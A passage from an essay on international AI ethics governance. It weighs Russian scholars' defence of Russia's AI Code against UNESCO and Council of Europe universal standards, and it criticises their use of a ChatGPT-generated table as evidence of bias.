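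Finally, they argue that outsiders, Chinese as well as Western, misread Russia as merely state-controlled. A Beijing research group had classed Russia as high in central control and low in collaboration. Their main counterexample is the Code, and they name the Bank of Russia, HSE, the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, Sber and Yandex among its contributors, which is more than Chernyshenko did in 2021. This is decent evidence that the state did not simply impose the Code. But the list has only state bodies, academics and companies, and no organisation for consumers or patients.

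The evidence of misreading is much weaker. The Beijing group used Chinese chatbots to help build its typology. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina answered with a table from ChatGPT and treated the differences between the two as signs of cultural and political bias. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how a country sees its rivals. The table also doesn't help their case, because ChatGPT too rated collaboration in Russia as low.

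The case for common standards rests on individual rights. UNESCO warns that AI can embed biases and threaten human rights, worsening existing inequalities and harming people who are already marginalised. It treats human rights and dignity as the cornerstone of its Recommendation. If every person has these rights, a government cannot set them aside by appealing to national tradition, and people whose own government neglects their rights most need an outside standard. Supporters can also point out that all 193 UNESCO member states, including Russia and China, adopted the Recommendation, which makes it hard to call its principles a Western imposition. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina themselves describe Russian theory and practice as largely oriented towards international standards, with UNESCO's text as a model.

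But a text that carries no penalties is easy to agree to, and far fewer states have been willing to accept a binding one. When the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach", as Irish Tech News reported. Two years later, neither Russia nor China nor any African state has signed it. She also said that AI must uphold "our standards", the kind of phrase that leads critics to ask whose standards are meant.

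The documents' wording also gives those critics some support. For the European Commission, a "human-centric" approach means complying with fundamental rights law. The OECD's text puts human-centred values alongside democratic ones. The Code's human-centred clause combines individual rights with tradition.

Still, the two sides share some ground. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina want a "multipolar architecture of responsibility", in which countries translate values between cultures and no single power sets the rules, but they keep a minimum of universal principles. The two sides disagree mainly about how much that minimum should include. It should surely require developers to tell a hospital that a program fails on old scanners, since neither harmony nor sovereignty gives them a reason to hide it. Public participation is a harder case because a society might prefer to leave technical decisions to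 experts it trusts, although finding out whether it does would require asking the public.
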